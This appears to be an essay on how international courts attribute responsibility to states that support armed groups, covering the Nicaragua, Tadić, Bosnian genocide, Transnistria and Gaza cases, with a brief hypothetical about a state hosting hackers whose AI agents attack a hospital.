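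The contras' dependence also had limits. The United States stopped authorising military aid from 1 October 1984, but the contras kept fighting. They still received American humanitarian aid, and help from private American donors gave them an alternative in Emerson's sense. The court concluded that the evidence did not show complete dependence on American aid, although the contras had been that dependent in the first years.

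Nicaragua also pointed out that new American money had preceded every contra offensive. The judges accepted that the contras might have had to wait for the money before they could attack, but said it did not follow that the United States had planned each attack.

Under the court's second test, a state is responsible for particular crimes if it had "effective control" of the operation in which a group committed them. The judges held that even a decisive American role in financing and supplying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations would not be enough in itself, because the contras could still have murdered civilians without American direction.

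The court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct. It found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, and had encouraged unlawful acts through a CIA manual that advised them on "neutralizing" judges and officials. A supplier can therefore be responsible for what it supplies without being responsible for everything the recipient does.

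*Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* criticises the court for treating American control of the contras' operations as unproven after finding such extensive support. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because the people who direct a secret war have every reason not to record their orders. But if the court had inferred direction from support alone, any government that armed a rebel group would have been responsible for every crime the group committed.

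### Overall control and the war in Bosnia

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN set up to try people for war crimes, adopted a looser test in *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999). Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro. The Yugoslav army had officially left Bosnia in May 1992, but many of its soldiers and weapons had stayed with the Bosnian Serbs.

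The appeal judges held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. The state doesn't have to order each operation, because an organised group has a chain of command that passes decisions down. The judges found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

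Even under this looser test, a state doesn't control a group just by giving it money, weapons and training. It must also take part in planning or coordinating what the group does.

The International Court of Justice considered the ICTY's "overall control" test in Bosnia's case against Serbia, which began in 1993 and alleged genocide across Bosnia. The judges found proof of genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims in July 1995. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), they kept both of the stricter tests from the Nicaragua case. They accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but thought it too broad for deciding what a state is responsible for, because it could make a state answer for acts it had neither committed nor directed.

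The Bosnian Serbs did not meet the test of complete dependence because their leaders had disagreed with the Yugoslav government over strategy, which showed some real independence. The evidence also did not show that Yugoslavia had directed the massacre or had effective control of the operation. Serbia was therefore not responsible for committing the genocide.

The court's vice-president disagreed. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, he argued that effective control is the wrong test, and overall control a better one, when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. If both already want the same crime, the state doesn't need to give orders, and a test that requires orders will miss its part in the crime. Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, later defended the looser overall control test too, arguing that earlier cases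 and state practice supported it.

Suppose a state lets a group of hackers use one of its data centres to run AI agents, and the agents disable a hospital's computers. The legal tests for control were written for people, so a court would probably treat the agents as the hackers' equipment and ask whether the state controlled the hackers.

| What the state did | Overall control of the group? | Effective control of the hospital attack? |
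|---|---|---|
| Provided the computers and electricity | No | No |
| Also helped plan the group's campaigns | Probably | No, without more evidence |
| Also directed the attack on the hospital | Yes | Yes |

The state could have cut off the electricity in all three rows, so this ability doesn't explain the differences between them. The courts disagree only about the middle row, in which the state does more than supply the group.

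### Russia and the schools in Transnistria

The European Court of Human Rights has given dependence more weight. The European Convention on Human Rights requires each member state to protect the rights of everyone within its "jurisdiction". A state's jurisdiction is usually its own territory, but it can include a place abroad that the state effectively controls.

Transnistria is a strip of Moldova that broke away in the early 1990s with the help of Russian troops. The Ilaşcu case, decided in 2004, concerned the separatists' treatment of four men they had imprisoned. The European Court of Human Rights held that Transnistria was under Russia's effective authority, or at least its decisive influence, and survived because of Russia's military, economic, financial and political support.

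The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Catan and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2012) is more revealing for a supplier. The separatists allowed only the Cyrillic alphabet, so they closed or evicted schools that taught Moldovan in the Latin alphabet. Pupils and parents filed complaints against both Moldova and Russia. Russia replied that it did not control the region and had nothing to do with the schools.

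The court found no evidence that Russian officials had taken part in the school policy or approved of it. It held Russia responsible anyway, because the separatist administration could not have survived without Russian support. Russia still kept soldiers and a large store of weapons in the region. The region also received gas from Gazprom, which the Russian state controls, and paid for only a small part of it. *The European Court of Human Rights*, a commentary on the case, describes the basis of Russia's responsibility as "continued vital support".

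This nearly equates sustaining an administration with controlling it. Under the Nicaragua tests, Russia would probably not have been responsible for the school closures, because nobody had shown that it directed them. The European court explained that it was deciding whether the events fell within Russia's jurisdiction, not whether the separatists were acting as agents of the Russian state. The legal scholar Marko Milanović has objected that this leaves out a step, because not everything that happens within a state's jurisdiction is the state's act.

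The judges considered the gas together with the soldiers, weapons and money, and Russia's part in setting up the separatist administration, so the ruling also doesn't show that energy supply would have been enough on its own. A country that only sold its neighbour cheap gas would have a much weaker connection to the neighbour's schools.

The court took a similar approach to eastern Ukraine. Strasbourg Observers (2025) reports that the court found the separatist areas to be under Russian jurisdiction from 11 May 2014 until at least 26 January 2022. There too, Russia had sent soldiers and influenced the separatists' military strategy, as well as giving them weapons and money.

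Moldova had a duty in Transnistria even though it had lost control of the region. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Paduret v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia* (2017) restates the rule that a state must still take what diplomatic, economic, judicial and other measures it can to protect people in a part of its territory it doesn't control. In the schools case, the court found Moldova had done enough.

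### Gaza's electricity in 2008

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from the Gaza Strip in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the coastal waters and the crossings into Israel. Hamas, an armed Islamist movement, took power there in 2007. That September, after repeated rocket attacks on Israeli towns, the Israeli government decided to reduce the fuel and electricity it let into Gaza. Residents and human rights groups challenged the decision in the Supreme Court of Israel in *Ahmed v. Prime Minister* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Al-Bassiouni*.

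Both sides agreed on the figures. Gaza needed slightly more than 200 megawatts at peak times. Israel supplied about 120, Egypt supplied about 17, and Gaza's own power plant produced the rest. That plant ran on industrial diesel, which came through an Israeli crossing. More than 90% of Gaza's electricity therefore depended on Israel, either for direct supply or for the passage of fuel.

Israel planned to reduce the supply on three of its ten power lines by 5% each, a total of about 2 megawatts, or 1% of Gaza's peak demand. But the lines had devices that would cut the supply automatically if consumption went above the new limit. Israel argued that the limit would make Gaza's authorities manage demand and keep electricity from workshops that made rockets. The petitioners answered that Gaza's network could not disconnect homes without also cutting off hospitals and water pumps.

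Israel replied that Palestinian officials had said they could reduce consumption on a line to keep a hospital running. If so, the people who ran Gaza's network would decide which buildings lost power, within a limit Israel set. Israel could pressure them to protect the hospital and disconnect the workshop, but it could not make that choice itself by reducing the current.

The case also showed how severe a complete cut could be. In January 2008, after 222 mortar shells in four days wounded seven Israeli civilians, Israel closed the crossing for several days. The petitioners said the power plant ran out of diesel and shut down. Israel then agreed to restore the supply to 2.2 million litres a week.

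The Supreme Court rejected the petition. It held that Israel had lacked effective control of Gaza since September 2005, because its soldiers were no longer stationed there permanently and it could not enforce order or manage civilian life. Israel therefore did not have an occupying power's general duty to look after the population.

But the court held that Israel still had to let in what civilians needed for essential humanitarian purposes. It based this duty on the armed conflict with Hamas, on Israel's control of the crossings, and on the relationship created by years of military rule, which had left Gaza almost completely dependent on Israeli electricity. The court therefore treated Gaza's dependence as a reason to impose a duty on Israel, even though it denied that Israel controlled Gaza.

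*The Law Applicable to Non-Occupied Gaza*, an article on the ruling, agrees with the court that Israel no longer effectively controlled the territory. The article places Israel's duty between that of an army besieging a city and that of an occupier. It mainly criticizes the court for not properly explaining the legal basis for this middle position. Without that explanation, it is hard to know how much dependence creates such a duty, or whether the duty would end if Gaza found another supplier.

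The ruling has offered limited protection in practice. In March 2025, Israel stopped humanitarian aid to Gaza and cut off the small amount of electricity it still supplied. Just Security reports that the Supreme Court expressly declined to review the legality of those decisions when it ruled on a later petition about aid.

### The two advisory opinions on Gaza

The International Court of Justice viewed Israel's control differently. Under the traditional rule, a state occupies a territory when its army actually holds authority there. Israel maintains that its occupation of Gaza ended in 2005 because it had withdrawn its army and Hamas, not Israel, governed the people there.

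In its opinion of July 2024, the International Court of Justice held that an occupier can keep effective control without soldiers on the ground if it has already established its authority and can still enforce it, including by sending its forces back within a reasonable time. An occupier that withdraws keeps duties to the extent that it can still exercise, and does exercise, parts of its authority in place of the local government.

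The court found that Israel had done this in Gaza. It listed Israel's control of the land, sea and air borders, its restrictions on the movement of people and goods, its collection of import and export taxes, and its military control of a buffer zone inside Gaza. Israel's duties had therefore remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control". Control here is a matter of degree, so a state can have some of an occupier's duties without all of them.

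The court did not include electricity on the list, although it had quoted a UN commission that counted Israel's supply of water and electricity as a form of control. In its October opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) added electricity and telecommunications when describing the background but left them out of its legal reasoning. The court therefore didn't settle in either opinion how much the electricity supply counted, and it didn't treat that supply as enough by itself.

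The second opinion relies more directly on the power to withhold supplies. The court found that Israel's effective control had increased significantly since Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. As evidence, it cited Israel's increased military control over large parts of Gaza and its blockade of all humanitarian aid from 2 March to 18 May 2025. But Israeli troops were also in the territory, so the court did not have to decide whether a blockade would have been enough without them.

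Israel told the International Court of Justice that it had made extraordinary efforts to help civilians during a war, and that Hamas had disrupted and diverted the aid. It also argued that its security concerns justified its conduct. The judges answered that such concerns matter only where a specific rule allows for them. They held unanimously that Israel must ensure that the population has the essentials of daily life, including food, water, fuel and medical supplies, according to the court's press release of 22 October. *ICJ orders Israel to allow aid into Gaza* reports that the opinion is not legally binding and that Israel quickly rejected it.

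Scholars were divided over Gaza's status long before these opinions. Those who think the occupation ended in 2005 stress that an occupier must keep public order and run civilian life, which Israel could hardly do while Hamas held power. Lawyers don't normally say that an army surrounding a city occupies it, even though the army also decides what goes in. The Israeli legal scholar Aeyal Gross has argued instead for a "functional" approach, in which a state has duties over whatever parts of life it still controls. Otherwise, a state could move its soldiers to the border and avoid all of an occupier's duties while keeping many of the powers.

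The court's approach is close to the functional one, though it never said outright in either opinion that all of Gaza had remained occupied since 2005. Some of the powers it relied on go beyond cutting off supplies. A state that collects a territory's import taxes and decides who may enter or leave is making choices a government would normally make. A power company that can disconnect a data centre makes no comparable choices about the AI systems inside.

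### Serbia's duty to use its influence

Serbia still lost part of the Bosnian genocide case. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that the court found Serbia had a duty to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, even though it did not control the people who carried them out, and had failed in that duty.

Serbia's duty to prevent genocide depended on its capacity to influence the Bosnian Serbs, which came from its close political, military and financial links with them. The more influence a state has, the more the court expects it to do, within the limits of international law. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Serbia had to try to prevent it, and could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts might have failed. But the court awarded Bosnia no compensation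 for Serbia's failure to try, since nobody had proved that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the massacre.

The court based this duty on the Genocide Convention and said it was not setting a rule for every treaty, so the duty doesn't automatically extend to an attack by AI agents. An older and more general rule might apply to the state that lets hackers use its data centre. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters, the same court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Once the government knew about the attack on the hospital, it would probably have to take reasonable steps to stop the attack, whether or not it had directed the hackers.

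Dependence on a supply can therefore create conflicting duties. Israel had a duty to let electricity through because Gaza depended on it, while Serbia had to put pressure on the Bosnian Serbs because of their dependence. If the data centre that the hackers used also ran another hospital's patient records, the host government might have reasons both to keep the power on and to act against the hackers. It would do better to have the hackers' accounts closed than to cut the building's power.
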